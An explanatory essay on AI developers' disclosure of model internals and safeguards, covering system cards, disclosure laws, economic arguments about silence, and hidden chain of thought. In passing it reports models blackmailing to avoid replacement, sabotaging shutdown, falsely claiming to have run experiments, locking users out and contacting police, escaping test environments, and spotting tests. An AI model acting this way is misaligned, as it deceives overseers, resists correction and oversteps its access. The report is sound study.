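# What AI companies disclose about how their models work and how they protect people

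## What there is to disclose about a model and its safeguards

Companies that train general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, publish some information about how the models work and what the companies do to protect people from harm. They share some in confidence with regulators, customers or outside testers, and keep the rest to themselves. Laws in California and the European Union now require them to disclose some of this information. People disagree about how much more companies should reveal, and to whom. Critics say that a company gains little by explaining its models and that competition makes it safer to say nothing. Companies reply that openness can help their rivals and people who want to misuse a model.

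### How developers make a model

Developers make general-purpose models through deep learning, in which an algorithm adjusts a program to fit examples, whereas programmers write ordinary software as a list of instructions. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the method in the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the research to which over 100 experts contributed. Developers train a neural network, which consists of many layers of small connected processing units. Each connection has a number that sets its strength. These numbers are the model's weights, or parameters, and the largest models have more than a trillion of them.

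Before training, the developer collects text, images and other material, much of it from the internet, and removes duplicates and some of the harmful content. In pre-training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next word in stretches of text. After a wrong prediction, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Over billions or trillions of examples, the model learns a great deal about language and the world, because that knowledge improves its predictions. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

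After pre-training, a network can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, the developer trains it further on chosen examples, then rewards some of its answers and penalises others. The rewards may follow people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, an automatic check of whether the answer is correct. For example, a developer can reward answers that give a helpline number when a user mentions an overdose, and training then adjusts the weights to make such answers more likely. No one writes a rule telling the model to do this. The developer chooses the data, the training task and the rewards, but not what any particular weight ends up doing.

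People rarely use a model on its own. Developers build it into a system with a chat window, web access, filters that block dangerous requests, and a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions the model receives before the user's first message. The same model can therefore have different protections in different systems. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic released one Claude model under two names. Claude Fable 5.1 is generally available and has filters against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 is offered to vetted people and organisations with some of those filters relaxed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers both and specifies which one Anthropic ran in each test.

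### What "how the model works" can mean

Someone who wants a company to explain how its model works may want to know how the model was made. The developer has records of where the data came from, how much there was, how many chips ran for how long, and which answers earned a reward. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on 100 points of disclosure, 34 of which concern the resources that go into a model. Twelve of the 34 cover data acquisition alone, including what the company paid for licences and what instructions it gave to the people who produced data for it. Training data and training computation (the total number of arithmetic operations that training takes) were among the subjects on which companies disclosed least.

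Developers' published descriptions of their data tend to be short. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one sentence on the subject, which states that the datasets were diverse and that filtering reduced the personal information in them. Anthropic gives a paragraph for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It names public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, calls the mix proprietary, and explains how its web crawler treats sites whose owners do not want them crawled. Neither company gives the amount of data or a list of sources in these passages.

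A developer can also disclose how its model behaves, including how it responds to harmful requests, but it has to run tests to find out. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with harmful requests in seven languages, across 16 areas of its usage policy, and counted 94.67% of the replies as harmless when the model ran without a system prompt. In its consumer app, the figure was 99.53%. Outsiders with access to a model can run similar tests, but they can't look up what went into the training data. A test result holds only for the conditions of the test, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often than they used to, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed.

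A company can also disclose what it knows about the computation inside the network. It holds every weight and can record every intermediate number while the model produces an answer, but nobody can explain more than fragments of what those numbers mean. Anthropic used an interpretability tool, which turns the network's internal state at a given word into an English sentence, to examine a session in which an early version of Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game. The model reported that its second strategy won "in my runs", although it had no way to run anything. The tool's output at those words described an invented experiment. Such a readout is partial, and it comes from another trained network. A company can keep findings like this to itself, but it doesn't have a complete explanation of the computation to disclose.

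"Model internals" is a common name for everything behind a model's answers, both how the model was made and the computation inside it. The term lumps together trade secrets and things scientists don't yet understand.

### Safeguards against catastrophe and safeguards for users

Companies use "safety" for two different jobs. One is preventing catastrophes, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or break into critical computer systems, or a model escaping its operators' control. Developers set thresholds for these dangers in advance. Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons is a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known kind of weapon. Its higher threshold is a model that could replace the rare experts needed to make a new kind. As a precaution, Anthropic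 treats Mythos 5.1 as past the lower threshold, but judges it to be short of the higher one. OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" in cybersecurity, its label for a model that can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

The safeguards that follow from such judgments include filters that check requests as they arrive, rules on who may use the model with fewer filters, and security against theft of the weights. Some apply before any customer has access to the model. OpenAI, for example, monitors what Astra does inside the company and alerts staff who can stop the work.

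Safeguards also have to protect individual users, who may be suicidal, caught in a delusion that a chatbot keeps confirming, increasingly dependent on the chatbot, or children. Much of this protection depends on how the model answers. OpenAI trains Astra not to engage in romantic roleplay with users it knows or predicts to be under 18, and not to present itself to them as a substitute for real relationships. OpenAI also has safeguards outside the model, including reminders to take a break and tools for parents. In October 2025 it introduced new tests for emotional reliance and mental health. Anthropic restricts its consumer app to adults and trains its models to point people in distress towards helplines, professionals, friends or family.

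Results for this kind of safeguard can depend heavily on which version of the product the tester uses. Anthropic had one of its models play users in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and scored Fable 5.1's side of each conversation against a rubric. Fable 5.1 responded appropriately throughout in 60% of the conversations without a system prompt, and in 94% with the system prompt from Anthropic's consumer app. The margins of error are wide (14 and 7 percentage points, respectively), and neither test included the extra filters and monitoring in the live product. A business that builds on the bare model and writes a careless system prompt may get a result closer to 60%.

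The evidence for the two jobs also differs. Nobody can count the catastrophes a filter has prevented, so a developer has to base its case on tests and on scenarios of attack or failure. Harm to users arises in everyday conversations, and OpenAI bases its tests for under-18s on some of the most difficult real ones. It warns that the scores therefore don't estimate how often the model fails in normal use.

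### The documents

A developer publishes a system card with a new model to report the model's tests, known risks and safeguards. A shorter card is often called a model card. The system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. Cards can change after publication. OpenAI revised the GPT-6 Astra card on three dates in its first month, once to correct scores on a health test that OpenAI had configured wrongly.

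A safety framework is a document in which a developer sets out which dangers it tests for and what it will do if a model shows them. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025.

Under its framework, Anthropic also writes risk reports, in which it argues, with evidence, how much danger all its models together pose. Anthropic limited the first report under the current policy, in February 2026, to a small number of catastrophic risks. It publishes a new edition every three to six months, and the August 2026 edition has 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). When Anthropic releases a model between editions, it explains in the system card whether the model changes the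 overall assessment. Because the risk reports are about catastrophic risks, they don't cover safeguards for individual users, which readers have to look up in the system card.

Two other documents, incident reports and training data summaries, exist largely because of legislation. California's frontier AI law, summarised in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up a channel for reporting "critical safety incidents", the law's term for events that a developer must report. Unlike a system card, which mostly contains tests from before release, an incident report describes something that has happened. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended this general kind of reporting in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* before the law passed, arguing that even perfectly designed safety policies will not prevent every serious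 harm. In the EU, developers must publish a summary of their training data, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a common minimum for its contents.

### One model, four readers

Suppose a developer releases a model called Heron with 1.2 trillion parameters, trained on 33 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) using 2.4 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The developer falls under California's law and has signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a set of commitments that companies can follow to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. It also writes risk reports, as Anthropic does. The code comes with a *Model Documentation Form*, which uses ticks to show who may receive each item: the EU's AI Office, national authorities, or businesses that build the model into their own products. The rows on size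 and computation below follow those ticks.

| | Public | Business customer | Regulators | Independent evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | If the developer chooses | "More than 1 trillion" | AI Office: 1.2 trillion. National authority: "more than 1 trillion" | By agreement |
| Amount of training text | Whatever the public summary contains | The same | AI Office: 33 trillion tokens. National authority: 30 trillion | By agreement |
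| Training computation | If the developer chooses | No entry | AI Office: 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations. National authority: 10²⁶ | By agreement |
| Self-harm tests | System card | System card, and answers to questions | System card; the AI Office can request more | Can run its own |
| Danger of catastrophe | Risk report, with gaps | The same | California: summaries of internal assessments | Full risk report, by agreement |

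The developer removes, or redacts, some passages from the public copy of the risk report. In a pilot report, Anthropic (2025) said it redacted text that would directly help people misuse a model and text that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. The code only encourages companies to consider publishing the exact figures on the form.

Heron's business customers would also learn the general type of its architecture, the kinds of sources its data came from, how the developer cleaned the data, and which uses the developer forbids. They can ask for more if they need it to understand what the model can and cannot do. A firm that wants to build a homework helper for teenagers might ask how Heron handles talk of self-harm without the developer's system prompt. The developer normally has 14 days to reply, according to the *Transparency Chapter*,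 the Future of Life Institute's online copy of that part of the code, and may still protect its trade secrets.

The AI Office gets the precise numbers only on request. It has to state a legal basis and a purpose, may ask only for what its task strictly requires, and must keep what it receives confidential. National authorities make their requests through the AI Office. In California, a developer has to disclose material without waiting for a request. *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, a guide to the statute by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists a safety framework and transparency reports for the public, and rolling summaries of internal assessments of catastrophic risk for the state.

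An independent evaluator, an outside body that tests models or checks a developer's claims, sees what the developer agrees to show, which can be a good deal. Anthropic gives outside testers versions of a model with its training against harmful answers, without it, or both, access that ordinary customers don't get. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reviewed one part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). For that review, METR had a version of the report with five passages missing from the public copy, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark each conclusion in its review that draws on evidence the public cannot see.

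## The case that competition rewards silence

Beyond what the law requires, developers decide what outsiders learn about their models. Critics argue that a company making that decision on commercial grounds will usually keep quiet, even if its safeguards are good, because it bears the burden of disclosure while others get most of the benefit. Economists have a well-known argument that companies will instead disclose, because silence would reveal which ones are bad. Much of the disagreement is about whether that argument's assumptions hold for AI.

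### What openness costs a company

If a developer explains in a system card how it filtered its data or which rewards worked in post-training, rivals can copy the method without paying for the failed experiments that led to it. Economists call the developer's resulting loss a proprietary cost. David Robusto, a policy analyst who had compared the documentation of seven models, described "a large competitive advantage to be gained from secrecy" in Tech Brew's *Report points to gaps in what tech companies share about AI models*. Robusto added that rivals might reverse-engineer a company's work from published details, and that documenting every update takes time and staff.

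Robusto's employer, Americans for Responsible Innovation, campaigns for AI regulation, but at least one company's documents fit the account. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 includes test results that embarrassed the company. Its passage on training data, reproduced in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, is as brief as the one in Anthropic's 2026 card and names only broad kinds of source. A rival could make more use of details about how the model was trained than of the embarrassing test results.

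Disclosure largely benefits people outside the company that does the work of disclosing. Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who says the people who need the information are a small minority trying to keep the technology from causing major unintended harm. Lawmakers need it too. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *There can be no AI regulation without corporate transparency* questions whether political leaders can make good policy when they know so little about AI. Other developers also benefit, because a published test shows them what to look for in their own models.

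*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then researchers at OpenAI, points out that the people an AI system harms are often not its customers. If a court buys software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, a biased prediction harms the defendant, so the court has less reason to pay extra for a fairer product. The seller in turn has less reason to publish evidence that its product is fairer.

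Published details can also be used against a company in court. Authors could check a list of the books in a training set to see whether they have a claim. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case, Bartz v. Anthropic. If a company published a test in which its model mishandled conversations about suicide, lawyers in an injury case could use it as evidence that the company knew of the danger. Families have already brought wrongful-death suits against developers. Silence gives only partial protection, since a court can order a company to hand over its internal tests, and a company that found a danger and hid it may look worse than one that gave a warning. The Bartz settlement shows how much money can be at stake, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic would have published a list of its sources if no one could sue.

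A company might accept all these drawbacks if openness about safety won it enough customers. Askell and colleagues doubt that it will, because customers can't inspect a complex model for safety, just as they can't inspect aviation software. A developer that tested for six months and one that tested for a week can both announce that safety comes first. If customers can't tell the two apart, they won't pay more for the careful one, which has higher costs and a later release. Customers could wait to see whose models fail, but that leaves people exposed while they wait and doesn't help if the failure is irreversible.

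### The reception of the Claude Opus 4 system card

Critics often cite Anthropic's experience of publishing alarming results. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a system card of about 120 pages, nearly three times as long as the card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In one test, researchers placed the model in a fictional company and gave it access to emails showing that a newer system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. They also prompted it to consider the long-term consequences of its situation. The model frequently threatened to expose the affair if the replacement went ahead. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, and Fortune (2025) described it as "denied ethical options".

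The card also described test scenarios in which users were committing serious wrongdoing. When testers gave the model access to a command line and an instruction such as "take initiative", it frequently locked users out of systems or sent evidence to journalists and the police. Anthropic wrote that earlier models had done this too, though less readily, and advised users to be careful with such instructions.

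Headlines followed, including Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025). Software developers were angrier about the model's reports to the police. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, had described the behaviour on X without making clear how unusual the test conditions were. He later deleted the post, saying that people were taking it out of context and that the behaviour was not possible in normal use. VentureBeat's *Anthropic faces backlash to Claude 4 Opus behavior* quoted a start-up founder who vowed never to give the model access to his computer, and another developer who wrote that the episode made people root a bit more for OpenAI.

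OpenAI's models behaved in much the same way. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Claude 4 You* that others had quickly reproduced the behaviour with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and with xAI's Grok-3-mini. The programmer Theo Browne then built a test called SnitchBench to compare models on it, and Willison (2025), in *How often do LLMs snitch?*, concluded that the problem was less peculiar to Claude than people had assumed. Anthropic later ran blackmail and corporate espionage scenarios on 16 models from several companies. According to its summary, reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), models from all the developers sometimes resorted to such acts. Longreads' *Why AI Breaks Bad* (2025) called the results for OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and xAI "exactly the same", which is a stronger claim than Anthropic's "sometimes".

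Mowshowitz quotes David Manheim's analogy of a car company that is the only one to publish how many people its cars kill. The company would look far more dangerous than its rivals, but it would also have the clearest incentive to reduce the number of deaths.

OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model, and Google had published the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after the model. Goldman reports that both companies drew criticism, but late or missing cards make a less dramatic story than the blackmail described in Anthropic's card. Goldman thought the reaction to Anthropic's card would probably make other companies less forthcoming.

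A detailed card gives every kind of critic something to quote, and publishing this one didn't satisfy people who wanted more caution, either. In *nostalgebraist's shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist called the advice to users "hilarious" because it amounted to saying that the model was safe unless someone gave it a pep talk.

The episode is good evidence that a company that reports a problem can take the blame for one its rivals share. The evidence of lasting commercial harm is much weaker and consists mostly of angry posts. Silence didn't fully protect OpenAI. Days after the card came out, Palisade Research, an outside group, reported that o3 had sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down. Anthropic kept publishing long cards, including one of more than 200 pages in 2026.

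### Why silence should give a bad company away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a proof that a seller will disclose its product's quality if it knows that quality, can prove it at no cost, and faces buyers who think carefully about what silence means. Economists call this result "unraveling", and *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews it.

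Suppose many AI companies sell models whose safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and buyers pay a price equal to the score they expect. If every company stays silent, buyers expect the average and pay 50. A company with a score of 90 can then gain 40 by proving its score, and every company above 50 gains something. Once those companies have disclosed, buyers know that the silent ones score between 0 and 50, and pay them 25. Companies between 25 and 50 then gain by disclosing, which lowers the price for those still silent to 12.5, and this continues until only the worst company has nothing to gain. Buyers can therefore get the information without a disclosure law, as long as they assume the worst of any company that withholds it.

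Now let disclosure cost 20, whether in staff time, help to rivals or legal risk. A company discloses only if its score minus 20 exceeds the price that silent companies get. Call the lowest score at which disclosure is worthwhile *t*. Silent companies have scores from 0 to *t*, so buyers pay them *t*/2, and a company exactly at the threshold does equally well either way:

*t* − 20 = *t*/2, so *t* = 40.

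Companies that score below 40 stay silent and receive 20 each. A company that scores 39 would have only 19 left after paying 20 to disclose. In general, the threshold is twice the cost of disclosure, so it reaches 100 when the cost is 50. At any higher cost, no company discloses, including the one with the safest model.

Buyers may also pay for only part of a model's safety, because some of the harm it prevents would have fallen on other people. If they pay for half, a company at the threshold earns *t*/2 − 20 by disclosing and *t*/4 by staying silent, and these are equal when *t* is 80. Four companies in five now stay silent at the same cost of 20, and all of them do at any cost above 25.

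If companies stay silent only because disclosure costs money, a law forcing all of them to disclose wastes resources, according to a 1982 result by Boyan Jovanovic that Dranove and Jin describe. In the version of the example where buyers pay for full quality, each company spends 20 on disclosure that mostly shifts money between companies. The case for a law is stronger when part of the harm falls on people other than the buyers, since information that is worth little to buyers may be worth a lot to those people.

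### Which assumptions fit AI

Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind full unraveling. If any one of them fails, the process can stop, and most of them look doubtful for AI.

| Assumption | Fit with AI |
|---|---|
| Quality runs along one scale | Poor. A model can have strong filters against biological misuse and still answer a suicidal user badly |
| Sellers know their own quality | Partial. Developers know more than anyone else, but their tests miss failures |
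| Disclosure is free | Poor, because of rivals, lawsuits and headlines |
| Sellers don't act strategically towards each other | Poor. A few large developers watch one another closely |
| Buyers pay something for every improvement | Partial. They have less reason to pay for the protection of strangers |
| Buyers all want the same thing | Poor. A security researcher and a school want different filters |
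| Buyers draw the right conclusion from silence | Doubtful. In May 2025 some of them preferred the company that had said less |
| Everyone knows the range of quality on offer | Poor. Companies test in different ways, so buyers can't line up the results |

Cigarettes illustrate the last of these. Dranove and Jin explain that no manufacturer wanted to disclose the long-term harm of smoking, even if its own brand was less harmful than others, because the news would have put people off cigarettes altogether. Similarly, a developer that advertised its model as the least likely to blackmail anyone would risk putting people off AI models altogether.

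The theory also assumes that sellers can't lie or conceal that they are withholding something. In the model in *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981), a salesman knows several facts about a product. He can report them, withhold them or be vague, but he can't state anything false, perhaps because the buyer can test the product or because the law forbids false advertising. If the buyer can also verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", the salesman discloses everything. These conditions fit some subjects in AI much better than others. Anyone with access to a released model can test how it answers, as Browne did, but nobody outside the company can check whether a card mentions every test the company ran.

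Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesman then reports only that many facts, choosing the most favourable. A company could therefore publish a long document of true statements and still leave its readers with a flattering impression, if most of them read only the summary.

A company with bad test results can also escape notice if other companies haven't tested their models. Suppose disclosure is free again, but half the companies have never tested, and buyers can't tell which half. Silence may then mean only that a company has nothing to report. In this version of the example, silent companies get a price of about 41, so every company that tested its model and scored below 41 stays silent too. Companies may also test less if they have to disclose whatever they find. Dranove and Jin cite theoretical work showing that sellers under such a rule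 may collect less information, as a drug company might run fewer studies of side effects. Anthropic had blackmail results to publish because it had tested for blackmail.

A company may not even know which results its audience will consider good news. Some readers saw the model's readiness to report fraud as a slightly misguided virtue, while others saw it as a reason never to install the model. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) considers disclosure when the audience's preferences are uncertain. A company in that position can at least avoid offending part of its audience by saying nothing.

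### A problem no company can solve alone

Askell and colleagues argue that developers may underinvest in safety even when all of them would prefer to be more careful. If being first is worth a lot, a company may spend less on testing to get ahead. Its rivals then have a reason to cut their own testing, and they may all end up in roughly the same order as before, with more dangerous products. Economists call this a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each expects to do better by not cooperating.

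The paper is about investment in safety, but disclosure can have the same structure. In a hypothetical example, two developers each decide whether to publish alarming test results. If both publish, neither stands out, and each gets a payoff of 3. If both stay silent, each gets 1. If only one publishes, it gets the headlines and a payoff of 0, while its silent rival gets 4. If *p* is the probability that the other developer publishes, publishing is worth 3*p* on average, and silence is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1. Silence is better by 1 for any value of *p*, so even a developer that trusts its rival to publish does better by staying silent.

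Changing the payoffs can change the answer. If customers start to ask why a company has no system card, and staying silent while the other publishes has a payoff of only 2, publishing becomes worthwhile once *p* exceeds one half. If reporters also learn to treat alarming tests as routine, and publishing alone has a payoff of 0.5, *p* only needs to exceed one third. Askell and colleagues identify five factors that matter: trust, the gains from mutual cooperation, the loss from cooperating alone, the advantage of exploiting someone else's cooperation, and the damage when nobody cooperates. They also note that companies earn trust by being open about what they intend and do. Silence therefore makes the safety problem harder to solve, because developers can't see whether the others are keeping their side of a bargain.

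Askell and colleagues' argument assumes at least a moderate advantage to being first, though they acknowledge evidence that companies entering a market later often do better. It also treats companies as caring only about profit, a simplification they don't believe. And a single-round game makes cooperation look harder than it is when the same companies interact repeatedly. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early. Askell and colleagues suggest that regulation, liability and market pressure keep them from racing to the bottom on safety, which would mean that competition does harm where those pressures are weak.

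### When knowing more makes a race worse

One theoretical result suggests that some secrecy could make everyone safer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random from a range starting at zero, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to the team's chosen safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A number called enmity measures how much teams mind losing. At 0 they don't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

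In one example, two teams have enmity 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2. If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose complete safety. Cutting safety by one percentage point would raise a team's chance of winning by half a point, but it would also add a one-point risk of disaster in the half of cases the team would have won anyway, so the gain and loss cancel out. If each team knows only its own capability, a weak team has a reason to cut safety, and the overall risk of disaster is 33%. If both teams know everything, the leader limits its safety to what its lead allows, because the other team could otherwise overtake it by dropping its precautions. A leader ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% risk of disaster. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk is 42%.

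The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give quite different results in other conditions:

| Teams | Enmity | Capability range | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if all know everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 0 to 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

With five teams, ignorance makes the race only slightly safer, because the extra rivals have already made it dangerous. In the last row, where teams are less hostile and cutting corners matters more than skill, full information is safer than private information, though complete ignorance is still safest.

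The result supports corporate silence only about capability, not about safety tests or the design of safeguards. System cards mix the two, since a test of whether an AI model can break into computer systems also shows rivals how capable it is. But rivals can try a released model themselves, so withholding its card hides little from them. The argument for secrecy is stronger for unreleased models. Even there, Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can interfere with building trust, and in their theoretical model less enmity always means less risk.

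### Reputation and large customers

One reply to the critics is that a company has a reputation to protect and demanding customers, and Askell and colleagues accept much of this. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years has reason to make its products safe, because failures could lose it sales, invite lawsuits or bring in burdensome rules. Whether it also has reason to publish how it does so depends on what people infer from silence, and a strong reputation can make silence less damaging. CLS Blue Sky Blog cites studies in which the top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and the highest-rated restaurants did not disclose their hygiene ratings, while middling schools and restaurants had more to prove. Customers may likewise assume that a famous developer's safeguards are good.

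Repeated dealings can also discourage openness. Dranove and Jin mention sellers who keep quiet about good results for fear of having to disclose worse ones later. A developer that publishes a full card for one model sets a standard for itself, and will face questions if it leaves something out of the next card.

Large customers are more like the buyers in Grossman's and Milgrom's proofs. A bank that wants a model for its call centres has the money and staff to test it, can compare several suppliers, and can treat a refusal to answer as a bad sign. So unraveling should work fairly well for risks the bank would bear, such as leaked customer data, but less well for risks to people it never deals with. The bank can also get its answers under a confidentiality agreement, which lets the developer reassure it without telling rivals, journalists or the public anything. But private answers haven't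 wholly replaced public ones. Wan and colleagues found that companies selling mainly to businesses disclosed considerably more in public than those selling to consumers.

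## The case for leaving disclosure to the companies

Some companies acknowledge that competition affects what they publish. OpenAI, for example, cited both competition and safety as reasons for secrecy in 2023. People who would leave disclosure to the companies think these decisions to withhold information are often sound, and that a careful company has its own reasons to be open about the rest. Many also expect disclosure laws to do more harm than good.

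### What OpenAI left out of the GPT-4 report

In March 2023 OpenAI announced GPT-4, a model that scored in about the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes it as a Transformer, the standard design for language models, that was trained on public and licensed data and then adjusted using people's feedback. OpenAI left out the model's size, the hardware, the amount of computation, and the details of the dataset and training method. It attributed the omissions to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

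The competitive reason is what economists call proprietary cost. The safety reason is that a criminal group or hostile government that learned how to build a model as capable as GPT-4 could leave out the filters and the training against harmful answers. OpenAI didn't specify which reason applied to which omission, so readers couldn't tell whether it withheld the model's size because of competitors such as Google or because of hostile states.

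OpenAI disclosed much else in the same document. It published GPT-4's exam scores, including one below the 5th percentile in programming contests, and admitted that it had accidentally included parts of one benchmark in the training data. A system card covered risks such as disinformation and over-reliance. OpenAI also planned to share further technical details with outsiders, who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. Choosing who receives which information in this way is easier to defend than disclosing nothing.

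One graph shows how finely a company can divide information. OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text, by training much smaller models and fitting a curve to their results:

*L*(*C*) = *aC*ᵇ + *c*

Here *C* is the amount of training computation, *L* is the loss, and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants that OpenAI estimated from the small models. The prediction was very accurate. The graph gives each model's computation as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers can see that the method works without learning how much computation GPT-4 used.

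### Why companies hide a model's reasoning

Many newer models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI announced one such model, o1, in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), and hid its raw chain of thought from users. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, quotes the company's reasons, which included user experience, "competitive advantage" and monitoring. OpenAI wanted to read the reasoning for signs of trouble. The model had to reason freely for this to work, and OpenAI didn't want to show users the unfiltered result. Willison, who builds software on language models, was unhappy with the decision and took "competitive advantage" to mean stopping other developers from training their models on the reasoning.

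Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. Companies often do it legitimately, for example to make a smaller version of their own model. The industry calls it "adversarial" when someone does it without permission. The copier may use a network of fraudulent accounts to collect millions of responses, then train a "student" model on them. The chain of thought is especially useful because the student learns more from the steps behind an answer than from the answer alone. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* quotes Anthropic describing Claude's reasoning transcripts as "the most valuable kind of data for this purpose".

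The companies present secrecy about reasoning as a safety measure as well as a commercial one. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, warns that copiers can reproduce a model's capabilities without its safeguards. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) gives the example of a copied model that helps with cyberattacks the original would have refused to help with. Anthropic accuses the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, of extracting cyber capabilities from leading American models to develop its GLM-5.3.

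Anthropic and OpenAI have both worked hard to keep their models' reasoning hidden. In October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, Anthropic said it had cut the amount that copiers extracted by 90 to 99%. It described the new safeguards as roughly as robust as the ones that stop Claude from helping to build bioweapons. OpenAI tested its models with automated attacks that tried to recover reasoning from an earlier request. The attacks succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

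OpenAI also tested how much a model's exact reasoning helps someone copy it. It trained two copies of the same student model on a stronger model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. The first student's training data included the exact chain of thought, while the second's included only what a customer sees, with a summary of the reasoning. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the first student usually did better after the initial round of training. After further training, it did better only with the largest amount of computation OpenAI tested, and the second student did better with less. OpenAI concluded that hiding the reasoning can limit the spread of dangerous skills. The results support a modest version of that claim, since someone copying a model can evidently get a lot from what any customer sees.

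Copying a model also requires many of its outputs. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the copy's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the copier can get. An independent evaluator who reads a few hundred transcripts under a confidentiality agreement gives a copier nothing to train on. The danger of distillation is therefore a good reason to keep raw reasoning from anonymous customers, but not from evaluators.

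### Which information would help a rival

The reasons for secrecy fit some kinds of information much better than others.

| Information | Use to a rival developer | Use to someone planning harm |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods and the mix of data | High, because it saves failed experiments | Indirect, by helping a capable group build an unprotected model |
| Raw reasoning in bulk | High, as training material | Indirect, through an unprotected copy |
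| Model size and training computation | Some, because it shows what a given budget buys | Little |
| How a filter works and what gets past it | Some | High |
| Scores on safety tests | Little once the model is on sale | Little, unless the company prints prompts that work |
| Number and type of incidents | Very little | Little, once the company has fixed the flaw |
| What the company did after a bad test result | Very little | Very little |

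The think tank CNAS (2026) names several ways for developers to catch up with the leading American companies: smuggling chips, renting foreign hardware, stealing secrets through industrial espionage, or distilling the leaders' models. Publishing a count of safety incidents would not help them do any of these. Keeping methods secret also matters less over time, since a leading developer in late 2026 would learn little from the methods of 2023.

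AI companies already share some information about incidents with their closest competitors. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google exchange details of distillation attempts through the Frontier Model Forum, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. This doesn't embarrass the companies, because the exchange is private and concerns attacks by outsiders.

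It is harder for a company to report its own failures, but some have done so. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed testing incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Other facts came out only through journalists. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. No competitor could use that information to build a better model. A company that withholds it is protecting its reputation, which is not one of the GPT-4 report's two reasons for withholding information.

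### The race to the top

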